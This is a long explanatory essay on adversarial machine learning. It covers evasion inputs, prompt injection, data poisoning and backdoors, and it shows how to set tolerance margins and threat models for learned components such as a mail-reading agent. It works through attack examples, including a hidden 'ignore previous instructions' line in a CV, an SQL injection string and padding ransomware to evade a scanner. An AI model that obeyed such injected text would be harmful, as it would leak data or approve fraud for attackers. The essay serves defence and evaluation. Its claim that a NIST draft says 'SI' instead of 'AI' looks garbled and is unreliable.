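# Why AI systems need a higher tolerance to interference than conventional software, and how to measure it

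## Interference, tolerance and the difference between written and learned components

Interference with a computer system is any change to its inputs, its training data or its stored model that pushes its behaviour away from what its owner intends. Engineers have defended ordinary programs against it for decades, but components that learn their behaviour from data, such as spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots, fail differently under interference. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, calls their weaknesses "different in quality from those affecting classical software". The study of attacks on these components is called adversarial machine learning, and much of it concerns how much interference a system can take before it stops doing its job.

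### A written rule and a learned classifier

Conventional software here means a program that follows instructions which people, or tools working for them, wrote out explicitly. For example, a website that requires passwords of at least twelve characters contains a line of code that counts the characters and compares the count with 12. Anyone who reads that line knows the result for every possible password, including those nobody has tried. They can also see flaws in the rule, such as that it accepts twelve letter a's in a row. Some software labelled "AI" is also conventional in this sense. The German review treats expert systems, whose decision rules people encode in readable form, as traditional IT.

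Now take a scanner that sorts files into harmful and harmless. Nobody can write down a rule that covers every harmful file, so engineers fit one to examples. Suppose the scanner looks at only two things: *a*, the number of times a file calls functions that encrypt data, and *b*, the number of ordinary text strings in it. With invented figures throughout, it computes

score = 0.9 × *a* − 0.02 × *b* + 3.9

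and flags the file if the score is above zero. A piece of ransomware with 4 encryption calls and 200 strings scores 3.6 − 4 + 3.9 = 3.5, so the scanner flags it. A text editor with no such calls and 500 strings scores −6.1 and passes.

The scanner's weights, 0.9, −0.02 and 3.9, come from training and were not chosen by a person. (Engineers often call the last one, which multiplies nothing, a bias.) The developer collects files with known labels, picks a formula whose weights are not yet set, and runs an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels often enough. The developer then tests the formula on files kept out of training to see how well it does on new ones. Real classifiers have far more than three weights, and according to the German review, people usually cannot work out why a trained system gives the answers it does, even when it performs well.

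A language model is a learned component of the same general kind, but vastly larger. Its weights, often billions of them, come from training it to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, mostly using text from the internet. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, selected sets of examples, then turns the model into something like an assistant. An agent is a program built around such a model. It sends the model some text, carries out the action that the output specifies, such as opening a web page or running a command, adds the result to the text, and repeats this until the task is finished. Most deployed systems are similar mixtures of conventional software, such as the agent's loop, and a learned model. They can also still be broken into in the ways that ordinary software can.

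### Where interference enters

The usual reference for attacks on the learned part is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is the most useful of these criteria for measuring tolerance, because it determines whether a tester has to alter the input, the training data or the model itself. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a public draft of a successor that concentrates on attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI".

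An adversarial input is constructed to make a trained model err during use. The ransomware author in the example can append 175 ordinary text strings to the file. Each string lowers the score by 0.02, so the total falls from 3.5 to exactly 0 and the file passes. The added strings do nothing when the file runs, so it still encrypts the victim's disk. A disguised file that no longer worked would be useless to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues list a "universal" attack of this kind, one that works across many inputs, against Cylance's commercial malware detector. Attackers can also succeed without clever mathematics. In a study the taxonomy describes, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial inputs made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

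Language models are open to a variant called prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the system fetches all reach the model as one stream of text. A sentence in an incoming email can therefore act as an order, for example to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. The taxonomy calls the injection indirect when a third party plants the text and direct when the user types it. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw, the mixing of data with instructions, to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on conventional software in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

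Attackers can interfere during training by poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. If poisoned examples drive the scanner's weight on encryption calls from 0.9 to 0, the original ransomware scores −0.1 and passes without any disguise. Attackers have tried this on working services. The taxonomy describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, where someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify that family. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels, since antivirus tools or other outside methods often supply them on such platforms. Language models are more exposed to poisoning. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys some of the listed domains can replace their content.

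An attacker can tamper with a finished model by adding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the attacker adds the term −50 × *c* to the scanner's formula, where *c* is 1 if the file contains a certain rare string and 0 if it does not. Files without the string score exactly as before, so a test on ordinary files would not reveal the change. The ransomware with the string added scores −46.5. In the German review's example, the trigger is a special pair of sunglasses, and a face-recognition model identifies anyone who wears them as a person of the attacker's choosing. The −50 would be easy to notice in a formula with four numbers but not among billions, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source code.

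Poisoning is something an attacker does and a backdoor is something a model contains, so the two overlap when an attacker uses poisoned data to create a backdoor. In the earliest published case, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one chosen class. The resulting classifier put any patched image into that class. An attacker using this method has to tamper with the training data and later present the trigger. But someone with access to the finished model can skip the owner's training data, retrain the model on data containing a trigger and pass it on. Plenty of poisoning leaves no backdoor. It may degrade the model on everything, which routine accuracy checks usually reveal, or change the answer on a few selected inputs without a trigger.

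The NIST taxonomy classes all of this as "poisoning" and calls direct tampering with the model "model poisoning". For measurement, it is more practical to use "poisoning" only for bad data and "backdoor" for triggered behaviour, however it got there. A company that trains its own model has to find out how much bad data the training can tolerate, while one that downloads someone else's model can't change the training data and has to find out whether the model is clean.

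### Accident and attack

Inputs and training data also go wrong without anyone intending it. Cameras add noise, users mistype, and people who label data make mistakes; the German review cites data sets in which as many as 30% of the labels may be wrong. Unlike an attack, this kind of disturbance has no direction, so its effect has to be calculated differently.

Suppose the ransomware file receives 400 random edits, each equally likely to add or delete one ordinary string. The additions and deletions mostly cancel, leaving a typical net change of about √400 = 20 strings. That moves the score by 0.4, but it would have to move by 3.5, which takes 175 extra strings. The chance of 400 random edits producing that many is below one in a million billion. An attacker who adds a string every time needs only 175 edits, because the effect of deliberate edits grows in proportion to their number, while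 the typical effect of random edits grows with its square root.

Accuracy on a sample of ordinary files is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, and their taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, not inaccuracy or other faults that arise without an adversary. Tests with random noise can still reveal weaknesses. An attacker can make any change that noise could make, so a system that fails under a modest amount of noise will also fail under an attack of the same size, though it may fail under attack even if it passes the noise test.

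### Tolerance and margin

Tolerance is the largest amount of a stated kind of interference under which a system still meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is to flag the ransomware file, the scanner's tolerance is 174 added strings. Its margin is that tolerance minus the interference it is expected to face. If attackers will add at most 50 strings, the margin is 124, but if they will add 1,000 because adding strings takes no effort, the margin is −826 and the scanner will miss the file. An owner would normally set the requirement for a whole class of inputs, such as flagging 99% of known ransomware. The tolerance is then the largest number of added strings at which the scanner still meets that requirement.

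The password rule, which requires at least 12 characters, rejects every 11-character password, so its tolerance to changes in which characters are used is unlimited. It also involves no training that someone could poison. The stored program is far more fragile, because deleting the 1 from "12" takes a single keystroke and makes the site accept two-character passwords. The owner of conventional software can guard against such changes by comparing the file with a trusted copy and reading what the alteration does. The owner of a file of weights can make the same comparison if a trusted copy exists, but usually cannot tell what the change does by reading the weights.

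None of these quantities means anything without a unit, and the unit depends on where the interference enters.

| Interference | Enters | Terms in Vassilev and colleagues | Unit of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | During use | Adversarial example, evasion attack | Size of change, number of attempts |
| Prompt injection | During use | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Number of attempts |
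| Poisoning | During training | Data poisoning | Number or share of poisoned examples |
| Backdoor | With the finished model | Backdoor poisoning, model poisoning, trojan | None: present or absent |

The size of a change can be measured in several ways, and the choice matters because a model can have a comfortable tolerance by one measure and hardly any by another. Suppose an attacker alters three pixels in an image, by 2, 3 and 6 steps of brightness. The ℓ0 measure is the number of altered pixels, which is 3. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line length of the change, which is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 6.

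When an attacker cannot see the weights and can only submit inputs and see the outputs, tolerance can be measured by the number of attempts an attack takes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks of this kind on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Tolerance to poisoning can be measured by the number of poisoned records or by their share of the data. One defence in the taxonomy, an intrusion detector by Madani and Vlajic, is designed for data in which less than 2% of records are poisoned. Two percent is 200 records in a set of 10,000 and 20,000 in a set of a million, which are very different tasks for an attacker. Neither scale applies to a backdoor in a finished model, so a more useful measure is how likely a search would be to find one if it were there.

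These units cannot be converted into one another. The scanner's owner cannot use a figure of 174 strings to work out how many poisoned files the scanner's training could tolerate. A tester cannot check a claim that a system is "robust" unless the claim specifies the kind of interference and the unit.

Two questions remain. The first is why a learned component should need a larger margin than a written rule that does the same work. It needs one because training settles its behaviour on examples and leaves others to discover how it behaves between them. The second is how an owner, or an outsider who has only the owner's test results, can find out whether a particular system has the margin it needs.

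## Why a learned component needs a larger margin

Unknown behaviour between the training examples is only the start of the case for a larger margin, since written programs have undiscovered flaws too. The full argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can write a specification that gives the right output for every input.
2. A language model enforces no boundary between the instructions it receives and the data it processes.
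3. An attacker can search for inputs that cause errors, and an input that fools one model often fools others.
4. When somebody finds an error, there is no single line to correct.
5. Outsiders can influence the component's behaviour through its training data.

If these premises hold, testing cannot show that errors are absent, attackers will find some of the remaining errors, and repairs will remove only some of them. Builders must then expect the component to fail occasionally under attack and design the rest of the system to survive these failures. Each premise has exceptions, and the one about instructions and data applies only to language models.

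### No specification for every input

The owner of the password rule can state its job in one sentence, and anyone can check the code against it, but a developer who trains a classifier to read traffic signs has no equivalent specification. "99% correct on the test images" is a requirement, but it doesn't define the right answer for any image outside the test set. There are about 10^24,000 possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, so a test set of a billion covers almost none of them.

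Most conventional software, such as a word processor, also lacks a complete specification, but its programmers can still specify particular properties and check the code for them. For example, they can check that no document ever makes the program write outside its own memory. Developers can likewise require that no change of up to 3 brightness steps per pixel alters a classifier's answer, and sometimes they can prove it. But this only ensures that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. The premise therefore holds for the task itself, recognising a stop sign, but fails for some narrower properties.

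### SQL injection and prompt injection

The NIST taxonomy traces SQL injection and prompt injection to the same flaw, the mixing of data with instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix that does not exist.

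SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a school's website looks up a grade by pasting whatever the visitor types into a query:

`SELECT grade FROM results WHERE name = 'Ada'`

If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the last part becomes `name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row and the page shows everybody's grades.

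Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder, `name = ?`, and the database works out its structure. The program then sends the visitor's text separately. The database compares the whole string, quotation marks included, with the names in the table and finds no match. It never interprets the visitor's text as a command, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack.

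David C gives an example of prompt injection in which a recruiter's system instructs a language model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements, and then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developer has no placeholder to put the CV in, because the model receives everything as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). The CV's tokens must be able to affect the output, because the model's job is to judge the CV.

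Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to prioritize instructions, putting tags around the data, or running a detector over incoming text. These measures lower the chance that the model will follow the hidden line, but none rules it out. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, since an attacker can phrase the same order in endless other ways. David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

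This argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model that keeps instructions and data apart. Nobody had designed one by mid-2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications for the third year running. It recommended designing the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

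David C also draws a warning from SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and became rare once better defaults spread. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application, but have no comparable default to adopt yet.

### Searching for errors

In the ransomware example, deliberate edits added up while random ones mostly cancelled out. For the same reason, when a component has many inputs, an attacker can succeed with changes too small for a person to notice.

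Suppose, in an invented example, that a classifier computes a weighted sum of the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 255, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier reports a stop sign if the score is above zero, and a certain image scores 300. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by 3 darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, so all 10,000 together lower it by 300, to zero, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

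If noise instead changes each pixel independently by 3 steps, up or down with equal probability, each pixel adds or subtracts 0.03 and the average effect is zero. The variances of independent changes add, so the variance of the score is 10,000 × 0.03² = 9, and the typical change is its square root, 3. The attacker moved the score 100 times as far with pixel changes of the same size, and that factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels.

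If *n* inputs each have a weight of size *w* and each change by *ε*, the attacker moves the score by *nwε*, while random signs typically move it by √*n* × *wε*. The attacker's effect is √*n* times as large, which is 10 times for a hundred inputs and 1,000 times for a million. When the weights differ in size, the attacker moves the score by *ε* times the sum of their sizes, and random signs typically move it by *ε* times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is then smaller than √*n*, and it falls to 1 if only one input has a nonzero weight.

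The attacker's advantage therefore comes from the decision depending on many inputs. A formula that a person wrote to add up 10,000 brightness values would be equally exposed, but people rarely write such formulas, and training routinely produces them. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but most behave approximately like one when the change to their input is small enough.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Without the weights, an attacker can query the system repeatedly, or build the attack on a different model and then try it on the target. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an exploit developed on one model may work on several, and that attacks can succeed without access to either the model or its training data. The attacker can then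 test the attack where the target's owner can't observe it.

How much this helps depends on the task. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described attacks on learned components as brittle, with high failure rates outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system fails if a single frame from a single angle reveals the launcher. Suppose the paint works on 99% of frames and the frames are independent, an assumption that favors the defender. Over 300 frames, or ten seconds of video, the launcher stays hidden with a probability of 0.99^300, about 5%. Someone sending malicious files needs only one to get through. If each disguised file has a 5% chance, again independently, at least one of 60 gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, about 95%. The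 premise is strong where attempts take little effort and one success is enough, and much weaker where the attacker has to fool a sensor continuously.

### Patching and disclosure

Suppose someone reports that the website accepts a password of twelve a's. A programmer adds a line that rejects any password made of one repeated character, and the password check gives the same result as before for every other password.

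Then somebody reports that adding 175 strings gets the ransomware past the scanner. Halving the weight on strings, from −0.02 to −0.01, raises the tolerance from 174 extra strings to 549, but an attacker who adds 550 still gets through. The change also causes errors on files that had nothing to do with the attack, because the weight applies to every file. A harmless file with no encryption calls and 300 strings, which used to score −2.1, now scores 0.9 and sets off a false alarm.

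Lohn and Hoffman found the same pattern in real systems. In a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise patterns, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Even after additional training on over a billion images, the same types of alteration still worked more than half the time. Defending against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none. OpenAI left a bug in its GPT-3 model because it did not consider the flaw worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. Fine-tuning costs far less, but it also adjusts weights that affect other inputs.

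Learned components differ from conventional software in degree. Lohn and Hoffman point to Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made computers run slower. They expect such cases, which are exceptions for conventional systems, to be common for learned ones.

This affects vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw so that others can deal with it before criminals exploit it. Most procedures direct the report to the vendor, who is expected to issue a patch. If the vendor can't produce one and nobody else is told, users remain at risk without knowing it. Lohn and Hoffman recommend also telling users, who can switch off a feature or add an independent sensor. They note that the UK government did not disclose flaws in software it regarded as "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. Applying the same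 reasoning to learned components would leave many users unaware of the flaws.

Repairs are also harder to verify when models adapt to their users. A vendor of conventional software can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the patched file, and a security team can check its copies against that hash. A face recognition model that has adapted to a phone's owner won't match any published hash, and an attack that works on one phone may fail on another. Dempsey argues that existing disclosure rules should cover AI as another type of software. This is compatible with Lohn and Hoffman's advice, as long as nobody who uses the disclosure channels assumes that a report will lead to a complete fix.

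### Data from outsiders

Conventional programs also contain outsiders' work, since most rely on open-source libraries. A reviewer can read a library's code to see what it does, though few people do. Reading a training example reveals much less, because its effect depends on the training algorithm and all the other examples.

A trusted supplier doesn't guarantee sound data either. Cryptography can show that nobody altered a data set on its way from the supplier, but *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that the data may have been wrong or poisoned before they left. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model.

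A company that collects and labels all its own data in a place it controls is much less exposed, because an attacker would have to break in first. The premise applies fully to models trained on text from the open web.

### Less tolerance and more margin

The claim that learned components have less tolerance than written software is easy to confuse with the claim that their owners should give them more. The five premises support the second claim better than the first.

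The owner of a learned component has to measure whether it tolerates less interference than a conventional program, and the result varies with the kind of interference and the program chosen for comparison. The tolerance the component should have depends on how much harm a failure would do, how well the owner knows its current tolerance, and what the owner can do if that tolerance turns out to be too low.

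Conventional software and learned components differ most in how much their owners know about the tolerance. Anyone can calculate from the scanner's formula that its tolerance is 174 strings. For a model with a billion weights, a tester usually has only the best attack anyone has tried. Suppose that attack needs 500 added strings and the owner expects attackers to add at most 100. The tolerance appears to be 499 and the margin 399. If somebody later discovers an attack that needs only 50 strings, the tolerance was 49 all along and the margin was −51. The owner of a learned component therefore has reason to insist on a larger measured margin, just as an engineer who is unsure how strong a beam is chooses a thicker one.

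A learned component could therefore tolerate more interference than the program it replaces and still need a larger margin, because its owner knows its tolerance less exactly and cannot easily raise it. But a model that recommends films needs little margin even if it is easy to fool, since a bad recommendation does almost no harm. If a component can't provide the tolerance its job requires, the rest of the system has to, for example by limiting an agent's permissions.

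### Objections

Written code can be extremely brittle. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into 64 bytes of memory without checking its length. If the name is longer, the 65th byte overwrites whatever is stored next. If that is part of the address where the program should continue, one well-chosen byte can send the program into the attacker's code. Flaws in written code are also common. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search software for vulnerabilities, and by 2 November maintainers had received 5,087 of the resulting findings and patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

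This refutes any general claim that conventional software tolerates more interference. It weakens the argument about margins less, because checking the length of the name fixes the flaw for every possible name. But the fix only helps once someone makes it, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings, though some reports were recent. The owner of an unpatched library therefore needs a margin too.

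Learned components also often tolerate random noise well. For noise to typically move the stop-sign classifier's score by 300, each pixel would have to change by 300 steps, which is more than the whole range of brightness. A conventional program, by contrast, can fail completely if a random fault changes one character of its code. A learned component may therefore need no extra margin for accidental disturbance, and the argument for a larger margin applies to interference that somebody has chosen.

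How much margin a component needs depends on whether anyone can establish what it does on untried inputs, not on whether it is deterministic. A network with fixed weights gives the same result each time it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because the surrounding program picks each token by weighted random choice, which a developer can turn off. A deterministic model is still open to attack, and may even be easier to attack, since an input that works once will work again. Conventional software can be unpredictable in its timing and still be provably correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proved properties of an operating system that hold for every order in which eight processor cores might carry out their steps.

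A more practical objection, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), is that most attacks on these systems will come through ordinary software rather than the model. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier mistook for a gun, but someone who breaks into the computer can simply swap the labels "gun" and "turtle". Schneier compares this with encryption, where attackers seldom break the mathematics because the rest of the system is weaker.

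Incident counts lend this some support. Coker reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if the list were ranked by number of recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. The count would also be low if few attackers had tried, and we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right. But Schneier also concedes that attacking a model through its normal inputs is safer than breaking into a network, and might scale better than hacking computers one at a time. This matters more now that there are agents, because sending an email can be enough to attack an agent that reads email. Even if Schneier is right about where most attacks will come from, the owner has to defend the model as well as the software around it.

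Finally, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* compares trained systems with human perception and memory, which are error-prone and open to manipulation. The comparison supports a larger margin, because businesses plan for the possibility that employees will be deceived. They cap the payments a clerk can approve and require a second signature above the cap. Attacking a model is also easier in some ways than deceiving a clerk, because every copy has the same weaknesses and an attacker with a copy can practise on it thousands of times without raising suspicion.

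### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification means writing an exact statement about a program and proving it mathematically, with a second program, a proof checker, examining every step. The proof holds for every input the statement covers, including those no test would reach. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that figure and describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They show that, in a mathematical model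 of a RISC-V processor running Linux, these programs will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes.

Other groups have verified larger targets. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, working with AI agents, took 102 days to verify xv6, a small operating system whose core has 6,657 lines of code, and found 11 bugs in it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Its agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checks so that people don't have to read them. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what the agents proved and how the processor behaves.

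These results weaken the objection that written code is brittle too. An owner can increasingly have whole classes of flaws in written code ruled out, and the gap between written and learned components widens as proofs get cheaper. The gap is widest where somebody can say exactly what the program should do. One of the xv6 theorems states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Nobody can write the corresponding theorem for a model that judges CVs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling, and learned components lack a specification.

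A proof also covers only the properties it states. The xv6 proof does not rule out data leaks between processes. The blogger kirancodes reported a memory overflow in the software that runs programs written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct ran on that software. Most software in use has no such proofs, so Schneier's attackers can still exploit plenty of ordinary flaws. But Schneier expected the models to improve until the software around them was the weakest link, and verification that takes little effort could make the models the weakest link instead.

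A learned component that writes proofs may fail often without doing much harm. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small conventional program that people can verify, and it lets the system tolerate any number of bad proofs. Someone still has to make sure the theorem is the right one. A recruiter has no such checker for a model's verdict on a CV, so they have to limit the harm a wrong verdict can do.

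## Deciding what the system must withstand

The owner of a system has to write down what it must withstand before anyone tests it. Otherwise the tester won't know whether the results are good enough, and the owner may be tempted to choose a requirement that the results already meet. The requirement covers which outcomes count as failure, who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and can access, how much the attacker can do, and how often the owner can tolerate a failure. Security engineers call the part about the attacker a threat model.

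### A requirement for a mail-reading agent

Suppose a company uses an agent that reads incoming email, summarises it and forwards messages to the right colleague. The company wants to limit how often hostile emails hijack the agent, but testers need a definition of "hijack". If an email tells the agent to send last month's invoices to a stranger, and the agent drafts the message but doesn't send it, testers may disagree about whether to record a hijack. The company therefore counts a hijack whenever text in an incoming email makes the agent send data to an address no employee has approved, delete a message or change an account setting. A short program can check the agent's log for all three actions.

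A hostile email could still cost the company money without making the agent do anything on the list. For example, it could make the agent put the attacker's account number into its summary of a genuine invoice, which an employee then pays. The agent would pass the test despite the loss, so the company adds altered payment details to its definition.

Some failures are also worse than others. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a system that detects false reports. Its guide treats labelling a true report as false as an especially serious error, because nobody then handles the report properly. A single error rate would hide this difference, so the owner of such a system needs a separate limit for each kind of error. The owner also has to set a minimum for useful work. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al.,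 2025) points out that a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. The company requires its agent to complete 95% of ordinary tasks.

Next the company decides which attackers to defend against. It chooses fraudsters who email strangers hoping to get money. It leaves out employees with access to the mail server, who could copy the invoices without using the agent, and records the omission so that whoever manages the server knows the agent's tests don't cover that threat. If the company named no attacker, testers would use whatever attacks they knew best, and might spend weeks making the agent write insults, which wouldn't help a fraudster get money.

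The fraudsters can send any text or attachment from any address. They can't touch the model's weights or its training data, so this requirement doesn't cover poisoning, which needs a separate one. A fraudster can buy the same product and practise on it, so the company assumes that they know the agent's instructions, how its filters work, and everything else about it except passwords. The company also has to determine whether they can see the results. If the agent answers some emails automatically, the fraudster can learn from each answer how the last attempt went, and a test without such feedback would make the agent look more tolerant than it is.

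The attack budget is the amount of interference allowed in a test, and it must be set in units testers can count, such as messages rather than "sophisticated attacks". The company estimates from its mail logs that 1,000 hostile messages a year get past the spam filter and reach the agent. Counting before the filter might give 20,000, and a requirement based on that number would be 20 times as strict. Without a budget, the requirement is impossible to meet, because an attacker who can send unlimited messages will eventually get through if each one has any fixed chance of success, however small.

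Finally, the company decides that it can tolerate one hijack in ten years. At 1,000 hostile messages a year, it will receive 10,000 in that time, so the highest attack success rate it can accept is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Without this limit, people would judge a test result by how it sounds, and 0.5% sounds low even though it would mean five hijacks a year.

One hijack in ten years is an average. If each hostile message independently has a 0.01% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijack in ten years is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A company that wanted a 90% chance of no hijacks in that time would need a limit of about 1 hijack per 95,000 hostile messages. The acceptable rate also depends on whose losses are counted. If a vendor sold the agent to 5,000 such companies, each receiving 1,000 hostile messages a year, and every agent just met the 0.01% limit, its customers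 would have about 500 hijacks a year in total.

The average also does little to limit a persistent attacker. With a fixed and independent chance of 0.01% per message, someone who sent 200 messages would succeed with a probability of about 2%. A person who learns from each reply can do better, and anyone who finds a message that works can send it again. The company therefore adds a second limit for this case, and its requirement reads:

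> The attacker is an outsider who knows the product but not the company's passwords, and who can only send email. The agent is expected to receive up to 1,000 hostile messages a year, and at most 1 in 10,000 may cause a hijack as defined above. An attacker who sends 200 messages and sees the agent's replies may succeed in at most 1 campaign in 20. The agent must complete at least 95% of ordinary tasks.

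Testers need tens of thousands of messages to show a rate as low as 0.01%. Whether the agent can reach that rate depends on both the model and the safeguards around it. The company also has to review the estimate of 1,000 messages regularly. If the number rises to 10,000, an agent that just meets the 0.01% limit will be hijacked about once a year.

### Comparing two test results

Suppose two vendors publish attack success rates for their mail agents. Vendor A sent its agent 1,000 hostile messages from a public collection, once each, and 5 succeeded, a rate of 0.5%. Vendor B gave testers 50 goals, such as obtaining a certain file, and let them send up to 100 messages for each. The testers reached 2 of the 50 goals, a rate of 4%, which makes B's agent look eight times worse.

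If every message to B's agent had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.04%, since 1 − 0.9996^100 is about 4%. On the same assumption, the chance that at least one of 100 messages to A's agent would succeed is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, which would make A's agent much weaker. But the assumption is rough, because B's testers could improve their messages as they went, and some of A's 1,000 messages may have been old attacks that its developers had already trained the model to ignore. Only testing both agents under the same threat model can show which tolerates more interference.

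Image classifiers have the same problem even when two testers use the same unit. A common test allows the attacker to change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255. One tester may give the attacker the model's weights while another allows only queries, and a classifier may pass the second test but fail the first. Neither test covers other kinds of change, such as the AESIA guide's example of rotating a picture of a car by 5 degrees. The rotation can change some pixels by far more than 8 steps, although any person would still see a car. Rando and colleagues describe the pixel limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It does let everyone who uses it compare defences.

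### Defining success for language models

A tester can easily tell when an attack on an image classifier has succeeded. If the classifier labels a picture of a turtle "gun", it is wrong, and a program can count such errors across a million pictures. Rando and colleagues argue that success is harder to judge with language models. Developers want these models to avoid "harmful" text, but people disagree about what is harmful. Even when they agree, they may be unable to check. For example, someone who isn't an expert can't easily tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Many automated tests count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, including harmless answers. A user can also produce harmful output by typing something harmful and asking the model to repeat it, but the tester learns hardly anything about the model from this.

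People can't read millions of answers, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. An attack that works on the first model may also cause the judge to mislabel the answer as safe, so the attack is recorded as a failure. A developer can also build a defence around the same judge, blocking every answer it labels unsafe. That defence gets a perfect score even if it lets harmful answers through, because the judge that scores the answers has already filtered them.

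The budget is also harder to set for language models. An attacker on an image classifier usually has to stay close to a given picture, but researchers let attackers on language models write anything. Some also let them retrain the model, which would make no sense for a classifier because the attacker could simply train it to be wrong. With no natural distance to measure, testers have to count attempts, hours or money instead.

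Rando and colleagues also report an opposing view, held by some researchers, that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than attacks on classifiers. On this view, a developer only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must still be able to give every answer in the right context. This holds when somebody can define the behaviour exactly. The mail company can, because its definition refers to addresses, deletions and account numbers. Success is therefore often easier to define for an agent that acts through software than for a chatbot that only writes. The operator of a health-advice chatbot has to judge content, so it needs written grading rules with examples, and several people grading the same answers to show how often they disagree.

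### What the EU AI Act requires

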